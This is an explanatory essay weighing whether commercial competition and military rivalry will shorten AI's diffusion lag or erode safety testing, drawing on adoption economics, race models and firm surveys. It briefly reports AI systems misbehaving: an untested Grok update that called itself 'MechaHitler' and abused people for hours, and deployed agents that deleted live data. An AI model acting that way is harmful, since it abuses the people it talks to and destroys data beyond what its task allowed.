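# Whether Competition and Military Rivalry Will Speed AI Adoption Past the Usual Delays

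## Why is new technology adopted slowly, and why might rivalry change that?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the people and organisations that could use it, including the changes in work that make it useful. It tends to be slow. Electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to spread through the economy. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide, effective use. Since 2025, researchers have argued over how long this lag will be for artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect AI to spread at about the historical pace. Others reply that this pace largely reflects peacetime conditions and adopters who could safely wait, and that companies with rivals and states with adversaries will move faster and take less care.

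### From invention to wide use

Much of the argument depends on what people mean when they say a technology has "arrived". *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model, a program that learns to write text from huge amounts of existing text. Innovation is turning the method into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Here the word also covers regular use, since a firm that buys licences and leaves them idle has barely begun. Diffusion is the broader process in which adoption grows and organisations, customs and laws adapt. In a software example from Narayanan's slides of the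 same title, the language model is the invention, the AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps is early adoption.

Electrification shows how long the last stage can take. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's retelling of Paul A. David's work, electric dynamos took nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station to make a visible difference to productivity. Electric power saved factory owners little while the rest of the factory stayed the same. The gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around the production line, which also required new process control, more freedom for workers, and different hiring and training. Firms across many industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

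The skills, data, procedures, suppliers and rules that a technology needs are its complements, and their absence accounts for much of the delay in adopting electricity. Cost can also slow adoption, and many households put off getting the internet in the 1990s until computers became cheaper. Habit can slow it too. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

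Testing also slows adoption where errors do harm, and skipping it can be dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, exist to catch such failures, and their reviews add to the delay. Some institutions are slow for worse reasons. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

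### The case for decades

For reasons like these, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that consequential uses of AI will spread over decades, not years. Their best evidence is a list they compiled earlier of about fifty applications in which organisations predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these applications still relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

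Narayanan and Kapoor say the forecast would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the limits lie outside the technology. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers have to learn it on the spot, sector by sector. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving on real roads could expand on the last. AI systems in late 2026 are far more capable than those of April 2025, but on this account that alone is not evidence for or against the forecast.

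Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their thesis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis. Fast adoption by an army would therefore not refute them, and their essay is not evidence that armies will adopt AI slowly.

They did discuss rivalry in civilian life. They accepted that companies have often raced to cut safety, and looked to regulation to prevent this. They saw countries racing to build models but not rushing to use them haphazardly, and they doubted that such a rush would start, since the accidents would happen mostly at home. They allowed that a government in a great-power conflict might accept such accidents anyway. They also acknowledged that their optimism could prove wrong if AI's competitive benefits are so large that the usual patterns do not hold, and the critics start from this possibility.

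### The critics' reply

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Its mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, faults them for looking only at the most conservative actors, which include hospitals and courts. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the speed.

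The boldest users matter more than the average one, partly because power can move to them while everyone else hesitates. The group notes that some government archives still resist computers, but thinks it matters more that someone far above the archivists won an election by using Twitter well. The group also thinks that general-purpose AI needs fewer supporting investments and changes than earlier technology did. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot types in the treatment plan, often without any decision by the institution, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal.

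The reply then narrows the question to three groups of adopters: AI companies, government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their newest models at once. A survey found that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which *AI 2027* had placed in late 2026. The reply concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories. Its position is therefore compatible with slow average adoption across the economy, provided these three groups adopt AI quickly.

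So far, rivalry has been more implied than argued. An aggressive adopter sets the pace for others only if they lose something by staying behind, such as customers, elections or battles. The argument is strongest with that premise added, because then only those who face no threat can remain cautious. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, supplies the premise for states. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but holds that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. This is advice rather than evidence, but officials who believe it may well act on it.

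The evidence in the AI Futures Project's reply is weaker than its logic. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but the total included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things, so headline rates of use can mislead. The contracts show that the Defense Department was buying AI, but not that soldiers had changed how they work.

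### What the two sides said later

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the reply "mostly talks past us" and argued that deployment is not diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and they think removing this old source of delay probably made diffusion slightly faster. But learning to use the model well takes as long as before.

In November 2025 the two sides narrowed their dispute considerably in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides agreed that until then, AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually, as industries come to trust the systems, build the infrastructure and hand over tasks. They also agreed that if developers build and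 deploy strong AGI within a decade, things will not be normal at all. The AI Futures side therefore gave up most of the claim that ordinary industry will adopt AI quickly before strong AGI. The passage covers the economy, however, and leaves open how quickly government and the armed forces will adopt AI.

Neither side has since changed its basic view. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He listed the remaining barriers as reliability, integration with existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge and regulation, and expected them to be overcome over a couple of decades rather than with the next model release. His team found that over roughly two years of releases, the accuracy of AI agents, systems that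 carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He also rejected the idea that the first country to reach some capability milestone will collect the economic rewards, because no single milestone is enough to produce them.

Narayanan came closer to a concession in the same talk. He called the adoption of coding agents particularly rapid, and said that many companies had "hastily rushed" to automate business processes and were now discovering problems, including agents that deleted live data. In April 2025 he and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. By mid-2026 companies, at least, were moving hastily, although by his account they gained little effective use from it. He was still defending the thesis in October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

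On the other side, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends decisive action by the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project evidently does not regard rivalry as irresistible, since it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, still expects automation soon. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that the full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to come in 2027. The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. If Kokotajlo is right, the period on which both sides agree could be short.

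### Faster, or less careful?

Critics claim that competition makes organizations adopt technology faster and less carefully, but either effect could occur without the other. Suppose two hospitals compete for patients, and each is considering a tool that predicts sepsis. One buys it early because of the competition, but runs it alongside its old procedure for a year before relying on it. That hospital has moved faster without becoming less careful. The other skips the trial and finds after some months that its staff ignore the alerts, so it has dropped a safeguard without gaining any useful time.

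The AI Futures Project's opening example has the same ambiguity. The social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours before the company took it down. The incident is good evidence of carelessness but little evidence of how soon anybody will reorganise their work around AI.

How much rivalry can speed up adoption depends on why adoption is slow. Sometimes adopters choose to wait because they expect prices to fall or others to make the early mistakes. A rival makes waiting riskier, so it can shorten this kind of delay. In other cases adopters can't move faster even if they want to, because they lack other things the technology needs or because testing can't be rushed. If a technology takes twenty years to reach wide, effective use, and adopters spend fifteen of those years waiting and five learning, a sufficiently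 frightening rival could in principle cut the total to five years. If they spend five years waiting and fifteen learning, the same rival could cut it to no less than fifteen.

Real delays can involve both choice and incapacity. Factory owners who put off electric power chose to wait, but they did so because nobody had yet worked out a suitable factory layout. If more owners had started sooner, they might have found one sooner, so pressure can shorten incapacity indirectly by leading people to start experiments earlier or fund more of them. Whether an obstacle is a matter of choice or incapacity can also depend on who faces it. A company cannot remove a rule that forbids its product, but the government that made the rule can suspend it, and may want to when under threat. This is one reason to expect rivalry between states to affect adoption differently from rivalry between firms.

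### What would count as an override

An override here means that rivalry greatly shortens a diffusion lag or removes safeguards that would otherwise apply. The lag runs from when a technology becomes available to when it is widely and effectively used, so a signed contract or a successful trial does not mark its end. Shortening the lag to a few years when comparable technologies took decades would count as an override, but moving a purchase forward by one budget cycle would not.

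How deeply people use a technology matters as much as when they adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose asking how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If organisations under pressure from rivals buy AI sooner but use it no more deeply than others do, that is evidence against the idea that rivalry overcomes the usual delays.

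The sign of weakened safeguards is that an organisation has dropped a test, review or human check that it used to require, or that peers not under pressure still require. An accident alone is not enough evidence, since careful adopters have accidents too, and a lack of accidents is not reassuring if the organisation has stopped looking for them.

Both kinds of evidence must also be linked to rivalry, because AI is cheap to try and reaches users instantly, so people might adopt it quickly even without competitors. The most useful comparisons are therefore between adopters who had access to the same technology but faced different degrees of threat. If the more threatened adopters were no faster and no less careful, the critics' argument fails for that case, even if everyone adopted quickly.

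## How could rivalry make adoption faster or less careful?

American steelmakers took a long time to switch to the basic oxygen furnace, although switching was eventually profitable for almost all of them. The furnace dates from 1949, but the first major US producer to adopt it did so only in 1964. It accounted for just 12% of US steel capacity in 1968, and 80% by 1980. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sorts economists' many models of such delays by whether the firm has rivals and whether it knows what the technology is worth. Both factors affect the delay a good deal, and having rivals does not always shorten it.

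### What a firm gives up by waiting

Suppose a firm can adopt a technology for 200 today, the cost falls by 20% each year, and the interest rate is 5%. If C(t) is the cost in year t, a firm that waits a year pays 0.8 × C(t), which is worth 0.8/1.05 × C(t) in year-t money. Waiting therefore saves C(t) × (1 − 0.8/1.05), about 24% of the current cost, but the firm loses one year's gain from the technology. It should adopt in the first year in which that gain is at least as large as the saving.

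| Year | Cost of adopting | Saving from waiting one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 47.62 |
| 1 | 160 | 38.10 |
| 2 | 128 | 30.48 |
| 3 | 102.4 | 24.38 |
| 4 | 81.9 | 19.50 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 15.60 |
| 6 | 52.4 | 12.48 |
| 7 | 41.9 | 9.99 |

If the technology saves the firm 10 a year, it adopts in year 7. If the firm has a rival, and adopting would also win customers worth another 15 a year, the gain is 25 a year and the firm adopts in year 3.

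But suppose the firm also needs trained staff and usable data, which take five years to build even if it starts today. Rivalry then brings adoption forward by only two years instead of four, to year 5. Even if the gain were 50 a year, which would justify buying at once, the firm would still adopt in year 5.

### Losing customers and getting in first

A firm's incentive to adopt a new technology depends on how much profit adopting would add, so losing customers to an adopter does not automatically strengthen it. Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, which Hoppe sets out, has two firms and four possible profits. Suppose each firm earns 100 a year with the old technology. If only one adopts, it earns 125 and the other earns 98. If both adopt, each earns 108. The first adopter therefore gains 25 a year and the second only 10. If the firms had to commit to adoption dates in advance, then at the costs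 in the table one would adopt in year 3 and the other in year 7. The first firm's adoption would lower the second's profit without making it adopt sooner.

That result depends on Reinganum's assumption that the first adopter gains more than the second. If being left behind cut a firm's profit to 75, catching up would be worth 33 a year, and the second firm would want to follow as soon as the first had adopted. This is strategic complementarity, in which one party's adoption makes its rivals more willing to adopt. It is more plausible for an army that could lose a war by falling behind than for a shop that could lose a few customers.

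Horn, Sacarny and Zhou found in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* that buying a surgical robot drew prostate cancer patients to a hospital. Hospitals that bought robots gained more patients than the market as a whole did, so some of those patients probably came from other hospitals. Robotic surgery became the dominant intensive treatment for the disease in six years.

Firms rarely commit to adoption dates in advance, so they can race each other. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that watch each other and can change their plans. If one firm plans to adopt in year 3, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. The planned adoption dates get earlier until being first is no better than being second.

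With the numbers above, a firm that goes first in year 1 pays 160, while its rival's purchase in year 7 costs the equivalent of 31. Going first costs 129 more but brings in an extra 27 a year for six years, worth 144, so it is worthwhile. In year 0 it would not be, because the extra cost would be 170 and the extra income 164. Pre-emption therefore moves the first adoption from year 3 to year 1, while the second firm still adopts in year 7.

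Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of a rival adopting first makes two competing firms gain equally, but that this does not generally hold with more than two. If adopting first brings little gain, both firms may adopt late.

In practice the rush to be first seems to matter less than the business firms lose to competitors. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, fitted a timing game to data on US hospitals buying MRI scanners. Competition changed the adoption dates substantially, but pre-emption accounted for only a small share of the change. Pre-emption had a stronger effect among American drive-in cinemas after the Second World War. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2021), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, estimated that it raised the number of early entrants by as much as 50% in mid-size markets, where firms were least sure whether a competitor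 would come. The journal version puts the figure at up to 40%. The long-run number of cinemas was the same with or without pre-emption. A rush to be first can therefore produce conspicuous early adopters without making most firms adopt the technology sooner.

### Learning from rivals, and losing out to them

So far both firms have known that the technology works. Now suppose it has an even chance of working, and everybody finds out whether it does when the first firm adopts it. With the profits above, going first is no longer better than going second in any year, because the second firm pays for the technology only if it works. In a model of Hoppe's own, a small drop in the chance of success can turn a race into a waiting game. In another model in the survey, by Marco Mariotti, it is possible that nobody ever adopts.

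Hoppe also found that a firm with one rival may wait longer than a monopolist would, because it has to share the market and so forgoes less profit by waiting. Waiting is often sensible, and a study of fifty markets in the survey found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that late movers did better on average.

Once the first adopter has succeeded, others no longer doubt the technology and can follow quickly. Learning from rivals can therefore delay the start of adoption and speed up the rest. But firms learn this way only if they wait for the result. A board that treats a competitor's purchase as proof that a product works may be copying a firm that didn't know either.

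Rivalry can also spread a technology without changing any manager's mind, if firms that have adopted it grow and the others shrink. Joseph Schumpeter called the process by which new firms keep overtaking old ones "creative destruction". This process takes time. If adopters start with a tenth of the market, and their sales relative to everyone else's rise by 30% a year, they take more than eight years to reach half the market.

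### Disruption and spillovers

*Creative Disruption* (Clement 2008) recounts a dispute over whether a secure monopolist would be slow to adopt new technology. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist sells less than a competitive industry would, so it has fewer units over which to spread the cost of a new technology. Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied that a monopolist has more to lose if a newcomer gets the technology first. It may therefore buy the technology early to keep the newcomer out, and then never use it.

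Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008) pointed out in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* that new technology often interrupts production for a while, which both arguments had left out. Boeing, for instance, planned to have suppliers assemble large sections of its 787 airliner in advance, but the suppliers fell behind, and Boeing had to take the work back and deliver planes late. If a firm misses 100 sales during a switchover, it loses 500 if it makes 5 on each sale, while a monopolist that makes 50 on each loses 5,000. Large disruptions therefore deter the monopolist most, so competition speeds up adoption even in Gilbert and Newbery's setting, though their result still holds when disruptions are small.

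The same reasoning may lead to the opposite conclusion for armed forces. Competition lowers a firm's profit margins, so the firm loses less when a changeover interrupts its output. For an army, the threat of attack makes an interruption more harmful, because a unit in the middle of retraining is less ready to fight. Danger could therefore make generals want new equipment more while also giving them a better reason to postpone the changeover.

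The pressure to adopt AI can also weaken as more firms adopt it. Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, treats AI as a forecast of demand. In the model, many small firms must hire workers before they know the price of their product, and a firm with a forecast can hire more before good times and fewer before bad ones. In Gans's example, if good and bad times are equally likely, the first firm to adopt raises its expected profit by 25%. As others adopt, the industry's output follows demand more closely, prices swing less, and the forecast loses value. Once nearly every firm has the forecast, adopting raises expected profit by only 11%.

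The effect on firms without AI depends on how much of their production relies on inputs they can adjust quickly, such as labour. If the share is more than half, adopters produce more on average, prices fall, and firms without AI earn less. If it is less than half, adopters produce less on average, prices rise, and firms without AI earn more than before. These firms may also be able to infer the adopters' demand forecasts from wages, which anyone can see and which rise when adopters expect strong demand and hire more workers.

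Gans assumes that no firm is large enough to affect prices and that the AI only makes predictions. A coding agent that cuts a firm's costs is closer to an ordinary improvement in production, where each firm that adopts it does put the others at a disadvantage. The model still gives a reason not to assume that competition will spread every kind of AI.

### Deploying before it is safe

A firm that adopts AI in year 3 can still test it properly. It is tempted to skip tests when a rival could use the time testing takes to get ahead, and more tempted when others would bear part of the damage from an accident.

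*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) puts these elements into a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's. In each period it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, deploy a less capable version it understands better. The most capable version gives a state better odds of winning, at a greater risk of disaster. If nothing decisive happens, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

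In a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the other state loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity, or how bad it is to see the other side win. Since e is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

They may still run the risk. Suppose both are at level 2 and e is 0.3. In one of the paper's illustrations, the safer version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 45% chance of winning. If both states wait for mastery, each has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 0.15. If one deploys the safer version now, its expected loss is 0.05 from the risk of disaster plus 0.075 from the half of cases in which the race goes on. The total is 0.125, so it deploys. The other state reasons the same way. When both deploy, the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time and each has an expected loss of about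 0.22, compared with 0.15 if both had waited. If e were below 0.2, waiting would be better for each.

More enmity never makes the race safer in this model. Stafford and colleagues think Russia might cut corners on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Britain probably would not.

The gap between the two states has a less simple effect, which is the main subject of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The state that is behind, the laggard, has only a crude version of the technology and does not yet understand it well. If enmity is moderate or the crude version rarely wins, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up and both states deploy. If enmity is high and the crude version has a fair chance of winning, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the former laggard can get the same performance at lower risk. The leader may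 also take more risk to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In the same illustration, with one state ahead, neither state ever deploys its most capable version if the chance of disaster is above roughly 20%, but both always do if it is below about 17%. Lowering that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy, making a disaster more likely overall. Lowering it further would reduce the overall risk.

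Stafford and colleagues got similar results when they assumed instead that a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and when they assumed that no level of knowledge was perfectly safe. Their risk estimates are, if anything, too low, because when the model had several possible outcomes, they used the one with the least risk.

The assumption of a decisive prize matters more. Few uses of AI, even military ones, would settle a rivalry for good, and a state has less reason to take risks for better logistics software. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory. When it varied what the states know about each other, those that discovered they were far apart competed less, while those that discovered they were close cut safety drastically.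 This is in tension with the earlier finding that a close race can be the safer one, so neither result reliably shows whether a narrow lead is dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues also assume that knowledge grows at the same rate whether or not a state uses the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of it comes only from use. If so, a state that simply waits may never learn enough to be safe, and a small early trial could be more careful. Finally, the model assumes that a state can deploy as soon as it decides to, without training staff or rewriting procedures. The model can therefore explain why a government would want to rush, but it can't show whether the armed forces could adopt the technology that quickly.

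## Do firms adopt technology sooner when they face stronger competition?

Firms in the same market often adopt a new technology at about the same time, but they may be responding to the same fall in price rather than to one another. A better test is to change what some firms believe about their rivals and see whether their plans change. Economists did this twice in 2025, using existing surveys run by the Bank of Italy and the European Central Bank.

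### Telling firms about their rivals

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, surveyed about 3,000 Italian firms with at least 20 employees on robots and AI. Each firm first reported what it used and guessed what share of similar firms used either technology. The researchers then showed a random half of the firms the actual share for their sector and size, calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, all the firms forecast their competitors' use in 2027 and reported their own plans for that year.

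Of the firms that did not see the figure, 93% guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the actual share. Seeing the figure raised firms' average forecast of their competitors' use in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. The share of firms planning to use robots themselves rose from 37.6% to 44.3%.

Plans to use AI changed so little that chance could easily account for the difference. The share of firms planning to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the share planning to use generative AI, which produces text or images, fell by 0.2. However, the estimates are imprecise, and real increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI remain possible. Among the half of firms that had most underestimated their competitors, plans to use robots rose by 11.2 points, while plans to use AI hardly changed.

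Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms take a rival's robots more seriously than its AI because robots are established and used extensively, whereas most firms with AI were still experimenting. About half of the firms that saw no figure already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. The study's design may also have contributed, since the figure covered robots and AI together and a manufacturer could have read it mainly as news about robots.

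A firm might follow its rivals because it fears losing customers, or because their choice suggests that the technology works. If fear were the main reason, the effect should be strongest where many firms compete. The effect on plans for robots was instead slightly larger in concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A dominant firm has less to fear from rivals but can still learn from them, so learning, which requires no competitive threat, probably explains part of the result.

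A firm's chance of planning to use robots rose by 0.704 percentage points for each extra percentage point of competitors it expected to adopt. If every firm reacted this way and foresaw the others' reactions, a subsidy that initially raised adoption by 1 percentage point would raise it by about 3.4 points in total (1 + 0.704 + 0.704² + …). This estimate is rough because the firms' expectations about competitors covered AI as well as robots. On these numbers, rivalry would amplify the subsidy's effect, but adoption would not keep rising indefinitely because each round of reactions is smaller than the last.

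### A stronger result for AI, but only at home

The second experiment dealt with AI alone and separated domestic rivals from foreign ones. In *Innovation without borders?* (2026), Baumann, Cullen and colleagues studied 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025, more than half of them with fewer than 15 workers. A random half of the firms learned what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined. All the firms then said what percentage of their investment over the next twelve months they expected to spend on AI. The average was 10.1% among the informed firms and 8.3% among the others.

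Every informed firm saw both figures, but firms had misjudged them by different amounts. A firm that had been wrong about its own country and right about the other three learned mainly about its own country. By comparing firms with different errors, Baumann and colleagues could estimate the effects of domestic and foreign news separately. Each one-point increase in the share of domestic peers a firm expected to invest in AI raised the firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points. A manager who came to expect 30% of domestic peers to invest instead of 20% would plan to spend 5.7 points more of the budget on AI, which is a lot when the average is about 8%. News about foreign peers led firms to revise their forecasts but had no detectable effect on their own plans.

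The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why their results on AI seem to disagree. Cullen and colleagues asked whether firms planned to use AI at all, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much they would spend on it. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned to spend anything, they found no clear effect either. Among firms that saw no figures, 78% already planned to spend something. So news about rivals may lead firms that have already decided on AI to spend more on it, without persuading the rest. The most common reasons firms gave for using little or no AI were that they saw no use for it and that they lacked the skills. A rival's success may change a manager's mind about whether AI is useful, but it does not give staff the skills to use it.

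Baumann and colleagues also found some sign that fear of competitors matters. The effect of domestic peers was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, and it was about twice as large for smaller firms, measured by turnover, as for larger ones. But the estimates for less concentrated markets and smaller firms are unreliable, because the information did not shift those firms' expectations enough. The two experiments do not show how much of the response is fear and how much is learning.

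Both measure plans, which firms may not carry out because costs rise, finance falls through or managers forget. Firms' plans for AI have been fairly accurate on average. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with this. But managers may be less likely to follow through on a plan they made minutes after reading about competitors. Cullen and colleagues hope to use tax and customs records to check whether the informed firms bought more robots.

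### Cash machines, iron ore and Chinese imports

Older studies look at what firms did, though without random assignment. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, studied when American banks installed cash machines in the 1970s. In a given year, a bank without one was more likely to install one if it was large or if its local market was concentrated. This suggests that competition slowed adoption. But in *Rival Precedence and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption* (1987), they found that a bank became more likely to install a machine once a rival had done so.

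The two findings are compatible. A bank with few rivals may have had enough customers to justify an expensive machine, and may still have hurried to buy one when a rival did. "Competition" can mean the number of firms in a market or the threat that a particular rival will take customers, and the two may have opposite effects on adoption.

For nearly a century, iron ore mines in the United States and Canada supplied the steel mills around the Great Lakes without serious foreign competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago at much lower prices. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) found that output per hour worked at the North American mines had barely changed for a decade, then doubled by the late 1980s. Most of the gain came from new work practices rather than new machines. For example, union contracts had reserved repairs for particular trades,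 so an operator might have to wait for a mechanic to make a simple repair. Under threat of closure, managers and unions gave up many of these rules.

The mines are good evidence that a severe threat can speed up organisational change, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as one of the slowest parts of diffusion. However, unlike the first owners of electric factories, the miners and managers already knew how to work the new way but had not agreed to do it. Even so, the improvement took several years.

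Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied a broader threat, imports from China, in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, using data on firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. Chinese imports might rise in an industry because its European firms were already failing, so simply comparing industries with more and fewer imports could mislead. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Some clothing and textile makers lost more protection than others, for reasons that had little to do with their own technology.

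The firms that faced more Chinese competition bought more computers per worker, took out more patents and became more productive. Jobs also moved towards firms that were already more advanced. Together these changes accounted for about 14% of the technological upgrading in Europe between 2000 and 2007, and roughly half of that came from improvement within firms. Campbell and Mau later argued that the patent result was fragile, but computers are a better measure of adoption than patents. Even if the 14% estimate is right, most of the upgrading had other causes.

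In the United States, by contrast, Chinese competition seems to have reduced invention. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched US patents to the companies that owned them. Companies in industries where Chinese imports rose more produced fewer patents and spent less on research. The fall was greatest among companies that were already less profitable.

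### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because some measure patents, which record inventions, while others measure the spread of technologies that firms usually buy, such as computers and cash machines. Research is expensive and may not pay off for years, so a firm that is losing sales may cut its research budget while buying equipment that lowers its costs at once. The American results are therefore weaker evidence about adoption than they first appear.

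How far a firm is behind its rivals also matters. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue this is because competition encourages firms that are level with each other to innovate and discourages those that have fallen behind.

Suppose a firm with a technological lead earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. When the two are level, they earn 50 each if they avoid competing and nothing if they compete fully. Full competition therefore raises a level firm's gain from taking the lead from 50 to 100. It also reduces a lagging firm's gain from catching up from 50 to nothing, unless that firm expects to go on and take the lead.

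Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested this in a laboratory with payoffs of this kind. They paired up participants, who could pay for a better chance of moving one technological step ahead. When competition was stronger, participants who were level with their rival invested more, and those who were behind invested less. Competition discouraged those behind more when each round had an 80% chance of being the last than when it had a 10% chance, because a participant who caught up had little time left to take the lead.

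In a separate 50-round experiment, pairs who started level spent less time level when competition was stronger, as the theory predicts. Total innovation still rose, however. The laboratory results therefore support the explanation for the inverted U, though they don't show innovation falling at high levels of competition.

This helps explain the American patent results, because the less profitable companies that cut back most were probably often the ones behind. It also suggests that competitive pressure will speed AI adoption most among firms that can still hope to match their leading rivals. The discouragement may be weaker for AI than for invention, though, because a firm that is behind can buy the same model as the leader instead of developing one. That makes catching up cheaper, at least where the difficulty lies in the software rather than in the firm's own data and staff.

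### How much AI businesses use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 10% of firms said in late 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. That November, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The jump in the combined series is therefore largely due to the new question.

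Under the broader question, the share of businesses using AI grew steadily from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question because of an executive order. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next, so the change made little obvious difference.

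Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms accounted for 32% of jobs. The share of jobs is higher because large firms employ so many people.

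Large firms adopt AI more than small ones, although small firms usually face more competition, so competitive pressure alone does not explain adoption. Large firms have more data and specialists, and they can spread the fixed costs of AI over more sales. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since AI may help firms grow, and an industry could become concentrated because its leaders adopted AI early.

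Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) examined this possibility in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They used job advertisements that mention AI skills as a sign of adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, US industries in which such advertisements grew faster also became more concentrated. For 2019 to 2025, they found almost no relationship.

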